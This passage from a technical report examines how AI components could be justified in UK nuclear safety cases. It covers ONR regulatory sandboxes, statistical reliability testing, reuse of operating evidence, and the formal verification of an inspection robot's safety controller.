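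The group suggested further protection inside the container. Engineers could break a task into small movements and have a conventional system confirm each one, instead of checking only the arm's overall position. Another monitor could measure the dust or waste the robot produces, since an unexpected increase might reveal a problem that the robot's sensors missed.

### Handing over to a person

The participants agreed that nobody can remove people from the system entirely, because people still design, configure and install it. They thought an operator should have to step in only if the AI fails. The system should then put itself into a safe state, show clearly what has gone wrong, and leave the operator enough time to decide what to do.

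This works only if something detects the failure. The inspection group thought it would be difficult to train an AI system to recognise a broken camera or lamp, and recommended protection that does not use AI. Adelard's 2021 templates included a neural network's confidence value as a way to detect unfamiliar surroundings, but NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which Adelard wrote for ONR, advises against relying on such values during operation because there is little evidence that they match the network's real chance of being right.

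Operators also need the confidence to overrule the AI. The inspection group wanted them to start by distrusting it, but noted that people tend to trust technology and that operators might eventually have to justify disagreeing with the AI. Operators may also lose skill, because a technician who takes over from the robot twice a year gets much less practice than one who does the work every day, yet has to deal with the cases the robot could not.

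### Locked algorithms and licence conditions

Participants recommended locking the algorithm before use and controlling every later modification. They thought a system that keeps learning could serve as an aid with no safety role, but that a dutyholder would be unlikely to justify it for anything more.

Mulvana and colleagues had reported incompatibilities with the licence conditions without listing them. The trial participants said self-learning might strain the current guidance on two conditions. Condition 22 covers modifications and experiments on existing plant, and condition 24 covers operating instructions. A robot that learns overnight may behave differently in the morning although nobody has assessed a modification, and its new behaviour may no longer match the written instructions.

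Even when the software is locked, the rest of the system can change. Motors age, lamps dim and temperatures change, and a small change in the input can have a large effect on an AI component. The participants therefore wanted some tests that are normally done at the factory to be done on site. They also found little guidance on how to maintain and periodically test an AI system, a possible gap in established practice.

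### Training data after a transfer

A dutyholder that moves an AI model to a new operation or phase should presume that the old training data is inadequate unless it can demonstrate otherwise. The executive summary omits this exception, which makes the rule look absolute.

A model learns from the conditions in its data as well as from the objects. A glovebox robot that learned to recognise metal samples under bright, even light might mistake a reflection for the edge of a sample in another building with older lamps and scratched windows. The designers may never have listed this lighting as a condition, because they did not know that the model depended on it. The participants wanted dutyholders to define the limits of the training data, monitor whether the system stays within them, and manage the data as carefully as the software.

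The presumption makes phased deployment harder. Each new phase may bring new conditions, so the AI's good record as an advisor does not automatically support a move to autonomous work. For instance, when a person controls the arms, the AI mostly encounters positions that a skilled operator would choose, but when the AI controls them, it may put them in positions absent from its data. The dutyholder can still use records from the earlier phase, but has to compare them with the conditions expected in the next one.

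### Why the group put no number on the AI

The glovebox group did not think a failure probability could currently be stated for an AI component. Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level had failed, and the group thought a number could encourage the wrong behaviour. For example, a team could start working to reach the figure and stop looking for ways the component could fail.

Where a failure could have significant consequences, the designer should assume that the AI has already failed, which means setting its probability of failure to 1 in calculations. ONR is slightly less strict with ordinary software. Under its *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the lowest failure rate that can generally be claimed for a computer-based system without a robust justification is about three in ten demands. The lowest that can be claimed for any single system is one in 10,000.

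Assuming that the controller always fails has a large effect on the design. In the earlier pond-boat example, the guard faced 8 demands a year and allowed 0.08 collisions. Under this assumption, the same guard faces all 4,000 obstacles and allows 40 collisions a year. Even a guard that fails once in 10,000 demands would allow a collision every two and a half years. This helps explain why the glovebox group preferred a container that can survive a collision. The rule might not apply to the boat because its estimated dose is so low, but a container breach could be much more serious.

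The ban on numbers applied only to the AI component. The participants still expected the dutyholder to show that the whole system met its requirements to a defined reliability. By 2026 the position had hardly changed, and NCC Group concluded that nobody could show that AI components were as reliable as conventional technology.

### Counting failure-free tests

In principle, testers can estimate a component's reliability without knowing how it works. By the earlier formula, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below a small *p* takes about 3/*p* failure-free demands, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

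| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If each glovebox test took five minutes, the 2,995 tests would take about 250 hours and the 29,956 tests about 2,500 hours, or 104 days without a break. One failure would normally mean correcting the software and restarting the tests.

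Nuclear engineers have done this for conventional software. Testers put the main protection system of the Sizewell B power station through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016, *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*). If all 5,000 were successful, the confidence in that claim is 99.3 per cent.

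The conditions for a valid count are much easier to meet with a reactor protection system than with a glovebox robot. ONR accepts such tests only for equipment that responds to separate demands, and every test must start from the same system state. A protection system responds to a fault by shutting down the reactor and is then reset. The glovebox AI makes decisions continuously, and each movement affects the next. Engineers might treat one complete task as a demand, but they would have to return the arms, samples and software to the same state each time. If the results are related, the count may mean very little. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures could, in the worst case, make a claim dangerously optimistic.

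Testers must also be able to recognise a failure. In the Sizewell tests, the correct response to nearly every simulated fault was to shut down. But it may take an experienced person to judge whether a robot has chosen a good way to hold a cracked sample, and making 30,000 such judgements would be a lot of work.

### Why a change undermines the count

The test demands must also occur in the same proportions as in real use. In an example calculated by Bishop and Povyakalo, a system passes 3,000 tests, of which only 6 are of a rare kind. If real demands have the same mixture, the tests rule out a failure probability above about 1 in 1,000. If the rare kind makes up 10.2 per cent of real demands instead of 0.2 per cent, the limit rises to about 1 in 25.

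This is because a system that fails on 39 per cent of the rare demands still has a 5 per cent chance of passing all six tests. If those demands make up 10.2 per cent of the total, failures on them alone could account for 0.39 × 0.102, or about 4 per cent, of all demands. Adding 300 tests of the rare kind would bring the limit back down to about 1 in 450.

That remedy takes little work if engineers can list the kinds of demand. They can for a reactor, because its designers have already catalogued its possible faults, but nobody has a complete list of the differences between camera images that affect the model's output. If 1 per cent of the samples at a new site are of a kind that the old tests never included, no number of those tests can rule out a failure probability of 1 in 100 at that site.

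Changing the model weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because they were run on a different model. In their 2021 report, Bloomfield and colleagues require reliability tests to use the same software version that the claim covers. They thought relying on data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component was probably infeasible, since nobody can explain how the versions differ. NCC Group notes that even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result, and expects any change to the training inputs to require complete revalidation.

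### Can old operating evidence still count?

It seems wasteful to discard a long, safe operating record because the surroundings have changed a little. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, developed a cautious way to use an older system's failure history when assessing its replacement. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply a similar method to an unchanged vehicle in changed surroundings. Their approach is the best answer to a rule that the old record must count in full or not at all.

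Their example is a self-driving car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. The method is Bayesian, which means that an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. The assessor does not have to specify every belief, only these three:

- There is an 80 per cent chance that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- There is an 80 per cent chance that the same is true in summer.
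- There is a 90 per cent chance that summer is no worse than winter.

The method then reports the lowest confidence given by any set of beliefs that meets these conditions. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the published confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 per cent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that about 120 more summer scenarios would have raised it by the same amount. The benefit of adding winter scenarios levels off, so a longer winter record would not close the gap.

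Even these modest figures seem too high. The following set of beliefs meets all three conditions. The last column shows each belief multiplied by the chance of 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure.

| Belief before the evidence | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer | Belief × chance of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.621 |
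| 10% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 0.082 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 0.030 |

The car meets the summer target only in the first two rows, so the confidence is 0.621 / 0.733, or 84.7 per cent. The method should report the lowest possible value, so 89.9 per cent cannot be right under the stated conditions. Without the winter record, the same approach gives 82.7 per cent, so the record adds at most two percentage points.

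The idea still holds after the correction, but it would give a nuclear dutyholder limited help. It requires a belief about the component's reliability before the count begins, which the glovebox group was unwilling to grant. The dutyholder must also have good reason to think that the new place is no worse. In the example, the reason is that difficult conditions make up 9 per cent of summer scenarios and 14 per cent of winter ones. A robot that moves from a clean mock-up to a radioactive cell is usually moving to harder conditions. Even in an easier place, a model can perform worse if it has never encountered that place before. The method also covers only a change of surroundings, with changes to the system, such as retraining, left for future work.

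A related method suits phased deployment better. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator limits early use and predicts safe operation only for a short period. Each safe period then supports a somewhat longer prediction. Participants at the sprint had suggested bootstrapping for the glovebox. They also thought a robot's hours of industrial use could support the production excellence leg for modest reliability claims, although Anderson had doubted that such records were enough.

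### Different questions for different uses

ONR and the Environment Agency were struck by how much the two lists of topics differed. They inferred that regulation needs to be flexible enough to suit each use, and that a framework or a set of principles would probably work better than detailed rules.

Two examples are weak support for this, and the lists overlap more than the regulators suggest. Both include changes to the system after deployment and the relationship between people and AI, which appears as handover in one list and as skills and interpretation in the other. The participants chose both sets of topics in the same sprint, so they may also have spread their choices to cover more ground. For example, they listed phased deployment only for inspection, although they had raised it for the glovebox too.

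A better reason for flexibility is that the same question led to different answers. For the glovebox robot, the participants dealt with AI failure mainly by strengthening the container and stopping the arm. Neither measure would help if an inspection system missed a crack, so they proposed a human panel and comparison with another model for that case. A rule requiring every AI system to have a safe state would suit the robot but not the inspection system, because there is nothing to stop when it misses a defect.

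## What nuclear regulators say about AI in safety cases

ONR assesses AI on a nuclear site under the same licence conditions and safety principles as any other equipment. Adelard advised ONR on whether this would work and concluded, in ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), that the safety assessment principles were strong but the guidance beneath them needed interpretation and further reasoning before it could be usefully applied to machine learning. For instance, engineers can reasonably be expected to understand a safety system that contains a neural network, but somebody has to decide what counts as understanding one. Adelard wanted ONR to clarify this and to write guidance on data. Five years later, much of the detailed guidance is still missing.

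### The joint principles of 2024

In September 2024 ONR and the Canadian and US nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. According to ONR's summary in *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the principles cover existing engineering principles, human and organisational factors, system architecture, management of the AI throughout its life, and how to document an AI assurance case. The regulators also sort uses of AI into four categories, based on how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be. The pond boat would have high autonomy, but its failure would be fairly harmless. A program that advises operators during a reactor fault would have little autonomy, but bad advice could have serious consequences.

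The three regulators are wary of relying on human supervisors. They warn, in a passage that NCC Group quotes, that people who assume the machine is always correct stop being an effective backup. They suggest conventional software as a safeguard, better training, alarms for questionable performance, and displays of the AI's uncertainty. Displaying uncertainty is difficult, given NCC Group's doubts about whether a network's confidence values match its real chance of being right. The regulators want developers to guard against complacency throughout the system's life, so a safety case needs more than evidence that supervisors stayed alert during a short trial.

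The joint principles are high-level, and each country still applies its own rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a separate strategic plan for regulating AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published a broad introduction to deploying AI in the nuclear power industry, which covers data, explainability and the human interface. In April 2026 the agency was preparing, with ONR's help, a further document on safety and security. There were still few examples of AI in operation at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety functions.

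### Why ordinary software evidence is not enough

In April 2026 ONR published research by Adelard (ONR-RRR-133). ONR draws two main conclusions from it. Researchers have not yet found a suitable way to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences, but licensees can successfully use AI in a wide range of applications if they combine it with other technology.

The first conclusion follows partly from the lack of a complete specification. NCC Group points out that engineers who could specify the right output for every input could probably write an ordinary program instead of using AI. Without a complete specification, engineers can't list every possible failure.

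This weakens both legs of the UK argument for software. Production excellence is hard to define because good practice in AI development changes quickly, so a standard may soon be out of date. Independent checkers mostly have to test the model from outside, and each test shows less than it would for simpler equipment. If a simple temperature control works at 10 and 20 degrees, an engineer may have good reason to expect it to work at 15, but a network that classifies two similar images correctly may still fail on an image between them.

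An autonomous robot may also begin a good plan with a movement so unusual that a monitor or supervisor mistakes it for a failure and stops the robot. The safety case therefore has to address unnecessary interventions as well as missed ones.

NCC Group calls the problems of specification and testing "effectively insurmountable" with current technology for all but the simplest applications. It still thinks a licensee could justify AI if the AI removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable and ALARP. This test is sensible but hard to apply without a failure rate for the AI. A licensee could start by assuming that the AI always fails, as the glovebox group did in 2023, and check whether the rest of the system keeps people safe.

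### How Adelard grades the risk

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) is the other part of the research. It contains a grid that also covers whether anyone would notice a failure, which the regulators' four boxes leave out.

| Can monitors or people easily detect the AI's failures? | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
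| Yes | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |
| No | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |

A robot arm that stops halfway through a task has obviously failed, but when an inspection system clears a cracked weld, its output looks the same as a correct one. Adelard leaves the frequency of failure out of the grid because it can be very hard to estimate for AI.

On a separate scale for autonomy, AI that only informs or advises is low risk, AI with limited control is medium, and fully autonomous AI is high. Adelard warns that AI that only advises could still be dangerous if it misled operators about a critical decision, so a low autonomy rating should not be taken as proof that a system is low risk. Adelard recommends developing and trying out assurance methods for limited control before attempting full autonomy.

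Adelard would introduce AI in four steps, starting with the least risky uses:

1. AI that does not affect safety functions, such as a program that predicts when a pump needs maintenance.
2. AI with some effect on safety that guards and other equipment can keep within limits.
3. AI that is hard to monitor, but whose failures are tolerable, for example because the system has a safe state.
4. AI in a safety-critical role, under tight restrictions.

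Even the first step needs an argument, because frequent false alarms from a supposedly harmless program could distract operators or strain other equipment. The second step matches the guarded sensor in Adelard's 2021 templates. In the third, Adelard would let a simpler AI model, such as a decision tree that people can read, veto the output of a neural network. This relaxes Adelard's preference in the templates for guards without machine learning. Using a simpler model as a guard makes sense only if engineers can verify it much better than the network it checks.

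The route map also has three phases of research. The first, to identify the gaps, should take one or two years. In 2026, five years after the first version of the plan, Adelard judged that the nuclear industry was still early in this phase. It expects AI to be first accepted for low-integrity uses in the second phase, and for uses such as control rooms only in the third.

### The second sandbox

ONR's second sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026. The Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator took part. Four nuclear companies supplied applications that they were considering or already developing, so the discussions could be more detailed than in the 2023 trial.

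All the applications analysed images or video using supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Each model had one task and would not learn during operation. The participants worked with mock cases built on much the same three claims as the 2023 trial. They also studied AMLAS, the method behind the SMIRK case.

#### Finding defects in welds

Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station, contributed the first use case. Radiographers examine images of welds for pores, wormholes and places where the metal has not fused, because these defects could lead to a radioactive leak. In the proposed system, one AI component would look for defects and another would decide which need action. A radiographer would then review every image with a defect that needs action, but only a sample of the images the AI had cleared.

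The target is a 90 per cent chance of detecting an actionable defect, shown with 95 per cent confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard. By the earlier formula for failure-free tests, detecting all of 29 representative defects would be enough. But the two components must meet the target together, because a defect reaches the radiographer only if both are right. If each were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the pair would pass on only 81 per cent of defects (0.9 × 0.9).

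Sampling the cleared films may not reveal the misses. If the AI clears five films with actionable defects and the radiographer re-examines a random 5 per cent of all cleared films, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the five is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

The developers trained and tested the models only on images of defects. Their tests can therefore measure how many defects the system misses, but not how often it would flag a sound weld. Too many false alarms would mean the radiographer had to go back to checking most of the films.

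#### Sorting and measuring waste

Sellafield Ltd and Nuclear Restoration Services, which decommissions old nuclear sites, contributed two AI applications for radioactive waste. In one, AI would outline drops of sludge in a video so that established algorithms could work out how runny the sludge is from the drops' changing shape. An operator would use the result to decide how much sludge to put in a storage skip.

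The preliminary target is to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. If the AI were right about 90 per cent of drops and its errors were independent, it would succeed with about 97 per cent of sets. But drops of the same sludge, filmed under the same lamp, could easily cause the same error. The safety case therefore needs tests on whole sets and a limit on how many sets may fail. The developers had no training data yet and were likely to create it by dropping materials with known properties on a test rig.

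In the other application, AI would replace people who pick out particular items of waste by sight. A gamma detector that does not use AI would then check the radioactivity of the items the AI identified. The manual process has sent no waste to the wrong category, and the companies want to keep that record while working faster. Their AI currently detects about 80 per cent of the items.

The gamma detector is useful because it measures something a camera can't see. But as ONR describes the process, it checks only the items the AI has identified. It could correct a wrong identification but not find an item the AI had missed, much as SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images could reject a detection but not add one. Unless another step finds the missed items, the gamma detector can't make up for the 20 per cent.

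### What the participants learned

The participants wanted licensees and regulators to combine knowledge of neural networks with knowledge of radiography, because a network specialist may not know which weld defects are dangerous and a radiographer may not know how a network fails. They also worried that radiographers and glovebox technicians could lose their skills over time.

Licensees that buy AI have to be "intelligent customers", able to judge what a supplier offers, but the nuclear sector has few people with the necessary knowledge. A supplier may be unwilling to reveal its training data or test methods, although the licensee needs them as evidence and remains legally accountable. The participants recommended considering accountability, updates and access to evidence early in any dealings with suppliers. ONR acknowledges that the short timetable limited suppliers' chance to join the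 discussions, so suppliers might see some of these problems differently.

Training data can be scarce because careful welding leaves few defects for a model to learn from. Developers could use images from other applications or create synthetic ones, but they would have to show that these resemble real defects closely enough. The same applies to test data, since 29 successes on artificial defects are weak evidence of how the model will perform on real ones.

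The participants thought that some changes would not require complete revalidation, and wanted to use an impact assessment to determine how much to repeat. NCC Group is stricter about changes to the data or the model, and expects all the tests to be repeated after them. The two views are compatible if the impact assessment is used for changes like a new lamp or camera mount, and all the tests are repeated after any retraining.

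The participants' main advice for the safety case was to work out how much depends on the AI. In some of the applications it had only a small role, and other steps would partly limit the harm from its mistakes. They also wanted a licensee to compare AI with the alternatives over the whole life of the system. That comparison could favour an application that adds a little risk now but clears dangerous waste sooner. ONR notes that there is often little operating data to support it, and that incomplete requirements make it harder to say what counts as a failure.

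The group also suggested strict controls in early operation, which the licensee could relax if experience showed they were unnecessary. The designers would have to plan for this from the start. For example, a waste plant might keep a manual sorting station until there was enough evidence that the AI could work without it.

### What "no fundamental reasons" means

ONR's main conclusion is that the sandbox participants found "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed concepts would be incompatible with the existing regulatory framework. This does not establish that any of the systems is safe, that a licensee has enough evidence, or that ONR would permit its use. ONR states that the findings rest on limited information and are not a formal regulatory position. A separate team would assess any real proposal, and the outcome would depend on its detailed design, where it would be used and the assurance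 provided.

The conclusion is also limited to fixed models that analyse images for one task, with people or other equipment involved in the process. It offers little support for a robot arm that plans its own movements, and none for a model that keeps learning.

The full report is more cautious than ONR's public announcement, which said the project had shown that "a wider range of AI uses can be pursued safely" within the existing framework. The report is the better guide because the project consisted of workshops, not safety trials.

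ONR also thinks the sandbox confirmed that goal-setting law suits AI better than detailed rules, which take time to develop. But for now it expects each application to need its own evidence framework, so the licensee has a lot to work out.

### Good practice for a new technology

A licensee that wants to use AI has little relevant good practice to cite in an ALARP argument. After the 2023 trial, the regulators said there was little established good practice to use as a benchmark, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. In 2026 ONR still called such practice "emerging" and said it lacked the extensive use and regulatory scrutiny needed to validate it.

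ONR has set up a policy team to review its main policy documents and hold workshops on misunderstood ideas, including relevant good practice (ONR, *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles*, 2026). This may make inspectors' expectations more consistent, but the legal duty is the same for new technologies as for old ones. A lack of precedent does not rule out AI, and the licensee must still show that the risk is ALARP.

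The draft assessment principles allow a licensee to use a different approach if it achieves equivalent safety, and ONR recommends discussing it early. New approaches that work may eventually become relevant good practice. For example, if strong containers became standard for autonomous gloveboxes, later licensees would have to use one or justify an equally safe alternative.

### The revised assessment principles

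ONR (2025) planned to publish its revised safety assessment principles in summer 2026, but its later *Safety Assessment Principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December as the target. The draft has 18 chapters, none devoted to AI. For software, ONR highlights a change of name from "computer-based" to "programmable" safety systems, a term that also covers devices such as programmable chips.

The draft does address using AI to write safety cases. The owner of the case must ensure that anything the AI produces is fit for purpose and tell readers where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis. ONR used AI in drafting the principles, with human oversight.

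Several of the draft's general principles also affect AI on the plant. Equipment that is not a safety system should not place excessive demands on safety systems. This supports a limit like the one in the pond-boat case, where the intelligent controller could trigger the guard at most twice a year. ONR also prefers designs that remove a hazard to designs that control it, so an arm that can't reach the glovebox wall would be better than one that relies on software to avoid it.

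For trial deployments, ONR does not accept short duration as the only justification for a raised risk. The licensee also needs suitable controls, a way to monitor the situation, and a way to recover if something goes wrong.

The draft allows a safety case to consist mostly of intentions, claims and principles during early design, but it needs developed arguments and evidence by the time of operation. Mock cases like those for the pond boat and the glovebox suit the early stage, and their blank nodes show what the developer still has to supply.

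ONR may soon revise the December edition again, as it is open to another revision for topics that need more time. Adelard's route map places updating the principles for AI in the second phase of research, which the industry has not reached.

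## An inspection robot whose safety argument is rebuilt from formal models

A safety case goes out of date when developers change a robot but not the argument about it. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose software that rebuilds part of the argument from mathematical models of the robot. They illustrate this with a scenario in which a small wheeled robot patrols a nuclear store, and they report no trials with a real machine.

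"Continuous assurance" here means an argument that engineers maintain during design, in operation and after each change. Only the design stage has been built so far. In the plan for operation, monitors would reopen a claim if an assumption about the sensors failed, or if confidence in the claim fell below a set level such as 0.95. After a change, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and decide which evidence to regenerate first.

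### The patrol and its three modes

The robot visits four points in a fixed order, measures the radiation at each and sends the readings to a remote station. It must stay out of no-go zones and end the mission early if its battery runs low. A safety controller sits between the motors and whatever is giving the commands, whether navigation software or a human operator. It compares each reading with two thresholds and has three modes:

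| Mode | Trigger | Speed | Outside commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Start of the mission | Full | Accepted |
| Caution | Radiation above the first threshold | Reduced | Ignored |
| Emergency retrieval | Radiation above the second threshold | Stopped | Ignored |

The robot continues its planned route slowly in caution mode, and in emergency retrieval it halts and waits for someone to fetch it. Abeywickrama and colleagues also call this second mode "immediate withdrawal", but in their scenario the robot stays where it is, which may be the most radioactive place it has found. The operator can't drive it out, because the controller ignores commands. A licensee would have to compare this response with letting the robot go back the way it came.

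The researchers match the three modes to three of the four risk categories in the trilateral principles, although the regulators meant those categories for whole uses of AI. The example contains no machine learning, which the researchers leave for later work.

### What RoboChart checks

RoboChart is a language for drawing robot software as states and the transitions between them. A tool translates the drawing into a mathematical notation, and a model checker called FDR searches every sequence of events the model allows. Unlike the program model checking proposed for the pond boat, FDR checks a model of the software rather than the code itself.

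The requirements cover the order of the route, the change of mode and speed after a reading, the blocking of outside commands, the permanence of emergency retrieval and the response to a low battery. The controller must also be deterministic and never reach a deadlock, a state in which it can do nothing more. The published results cover these last two properties, which FDR found to hold across 209 states, with 415 transitions when it ignored time and 624 when it included it.

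After a radiation reading, the printed rule for changing speed allows only the matching command, which is full speed for a safe level, reduced speed for a warning level and stop for a critical level. FDR checks that the controller never does anything the rule forbids, but a controller that took a reading and then did nothing would pass this check. The deadlock check rules out such a controller because it requires the controller to be able to do something next, and the rule allows only the correct speed command. A safety case should therefore explain why it needs both results. Neither check sets a time limit, so the requirement for an immediate change of speed needs its own check.

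FDR also treats each reading as correct. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) describes earlier work on a rover in a simulated nuclear store, where readings below 120 were classed as green, those from 120 to 250 as orange, and those of 250 or more as red. The simulated sensor always gave the same value in the same place, but a real sensor's readings fluctuate. If the true level were 260 and the readings varied with a standard deviation of 10, about 16 per cent of them would fall below 250. The software would then correctly follow the rule for orange areas even though the rover was in a red one.

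### What PRISM calculates

PRISM is a model checker for probabilities. Abeywickrama and colleagues use it on a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each step from one to the next. Here a state records the robot's location, battery charge, latest reading and mode. The main inputs are:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of a critical reading at a stop | 2% |
| Chance of a warning reading at a stop | 8% |
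| Chance of entering a forbidden zone on any move | 1% |
| Battery charge used per move | 20 points in patrol, 10 in caution |
| Minimum charge for continuing | 30% |

The paper gives no source for any of these values, so the results illustrate the method and are not estimates for a real store.

The researchers wrote 17 properties for PRISM to check. Eleven have numerical values, such as the probability that the mission succeeds, and six are guarantees that are either true or false. The main numbers below come from a hand calculation based on the printed model. The last column shows how they would change if the safety controller always acted before the robot's next move.

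| Outcome | Printed model | Controller always acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Robot completes the route | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| Robot enters a forbidden zone | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Robot stops for good in emergency retrieval | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Battery falls below 30% | 83% | 71% |

The columns differ because PRISM chooses at random, with equal chances, when several commands in this kind of model could run next. After a critical reading, the robot is as likely to drive on as the controller is to stop it. The chance of success is therefore

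0.99⁴ × 0.99³ = 0.932

The first factor is the chance of avoiding forbidden zones on all four moves. The second is the chance of getting past three intermediate stops. Each stop has a 2 per cent chance of a critical reading, and only half of those readings halt the robot. In the written description, a critical reading triggers an immediate change of mode, so the printed model understates the frequency of emergency stops by half.

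In the model, a robot that starts fully charged has at least 40 per cent of its battery left before its last move, so the low-battery abort can never happen. The robot usually finishes with 20 per cent, which is below the stated minimum, yet the mission still counts as a success. The expected number of radiation exposures before the mission ends has no finite value, because a robot in emergency retrieval never reaches an end state.

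Three of the six guarantees hold, so the robot always has the right speed for its mode. The other three fail because their formulas don't express what the researchers intended.

| Intended guarantee | What the formula requires |
|---|---|
| A warning reading always triggers caution mode | Every mission includes a warning reading in caution mode |
| A critical reading always triggers emergency retrieval | Every mission includes a critical reading in emergency retrieval |
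| The operator never gives commands outside patrol mode | No mission leaves patrol mode after the operator has given a command |

Most missions have no warning reading, so even a perfect controller would fail the first test. The formula should require caution mode to follow whenever a warning reading occurs. These mistakes are easy to correct, but an automatic tool would copy the results into a safety case without detecting the errors in the formulas.

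### Testing a model against a simulation

*Corroborative Verification and Validation of an Autonomous Warehouse Inspection Robot* (Baldwin, 2025), a University of Manchester dissertation, shows how a developer can give such a model better inputs. It models a robot that visits six points in order, reads a marker at each and returns to its dock. Most inputs came from published data. For example, robots in an earlier navigation trial needed to recover from a blockage or similar problem 0.00279 times per metre, which gives about a 5.4 per cent chance of at least one recovery on a 20-metre leg.

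Baldwin then compared PRISM's results with 276 missions in a detailed simulator and counted them as agreeing if PRISM's figure lay within the simulation's 95 per cent interval. All seven measures passed, including these four:

| Measure | PRISM | Simulation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot returns to the dock | 99.4% | 99.6% | 98.3–100% |
| Robot visits all six points | 96.1% | 93.8% | 90.5–96.2% |
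| Robot docks early with a low battery | 3.5% | 5.8% | 3.5–9.0% |
| Robot needs at least one recovery | 28.6% | 30.1% | 24.9–35.7% |

This test is easier to pass with fewer runs, because the intervals are wider. With ten times as many missions and the same success rate, the interval for visiting all six points would be roughly 92.9 to 94.7 per cent, and PRISM's figure would fall outside it. The battery results are also not fully independent, because both models use the same equation for power.

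Only one simulated robot failed to return. It reached the last point just as its battery hit the low limit, received two docking commands at once, rejected both and stayed there until its battery ran out. The PRISM model did not include this fault, and most of the failures it predicted came from unsuccessful recoveries. The totals agreed although the causes differed, so a safety case that recorded only the totals would have missed a software fault.

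The inputs also depend on the surroundings. The robot read every marker under normal lighting but only 69 per cent with the aisle lights off, so a nuclear store would need its own measurements. If conditions stayed the same, 299 moves (about 75 missions) without the patrol robot entering a forbidden zone would support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that its chance of entering one is at most 1 per cent per move.

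### How the software rebuilds the argument

Abeywickrama and colleagues' program, PRISM2GSN, is a plugin for Eclipse, a common programming environment. It works as follows:

1. An engineer edits the file of properties and saves it.
2. The plugin finds the matching PRISM model and runs the checks in the background.
3. It extracts each result from PRISM's output.
4. It writes an argument in GSN. The top goal is that the robot satisfies the set of properties, and each property has its own goal below, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as evidence.
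5. The engineer opens the argument in AdvoCATE, a tool for editing assurance cases, and adds notes by hand. A note might identify the monitor that will check an assumption, or estimate the cost of producing the evidence again.

This keeps each claim, its formula and its latest result together, whereas an engineer copying 17 results by hand could easily paste in an old one. It also lets reviewers trace a claim to the calculation behind it, as ONR expects.

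Some links still depend on people. The plugin reacts to changes in the property file, so an engineer who changes only a probability in the separate model file may leave an old result in the argument. Engineers also have to link the RoboChart results themselves. The paper doesn't explain whether the handwritten notes survive when the plugin rebuilds the argument.

The top goal also has a problem, because the robot can satisfy a guarantee but not a query for a number unless someone sets a limit. At one mission a day, a 3.9 per cent chance per mission of entering a forbidden zone means about 14 entries a year. That might be acceptable if the zone only protects a clean floor, but not if it contains a fragile waste package.

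The plugin cannot check whether the model matches the robot and the site. If engineers doubled the chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move and reran the checks, the chance over the whole mission would rise from 3.9 to 7.6 per cent. But if the floor became slippery and the real robot started to slide, the argument would stay the same because the files would not change. The planned monitors might detect this, but only if someone had recognised the floor's grip as an assumption and found a way to measure it.

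The two models also seem inconsistent. The RoboChart rule requires a full-speed command after a safe reading, even if the previous reading was a warning, but in the PRISM model, a robot in caution mode never returns to patrol. Each model could pass all its own checks despite this inconsistency, so a reviewer has to compare them. On a licensed site, somebody would also have to approve the change to the robot, however quickly the software updated the argument.

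### Automating more of the evidence

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) automates the RoboChart link that the Manchester team makes by hand. An engineer writes each requirement using a sentence template, such as "When [event] occurs, [event] shall also be seen". Software turns the sentence into a formula, sends it to FDR, PRISM or the theorem prover Isabelle, and puts the result into the assurance case. Isabelle helps with models that have too many states to search one by one.

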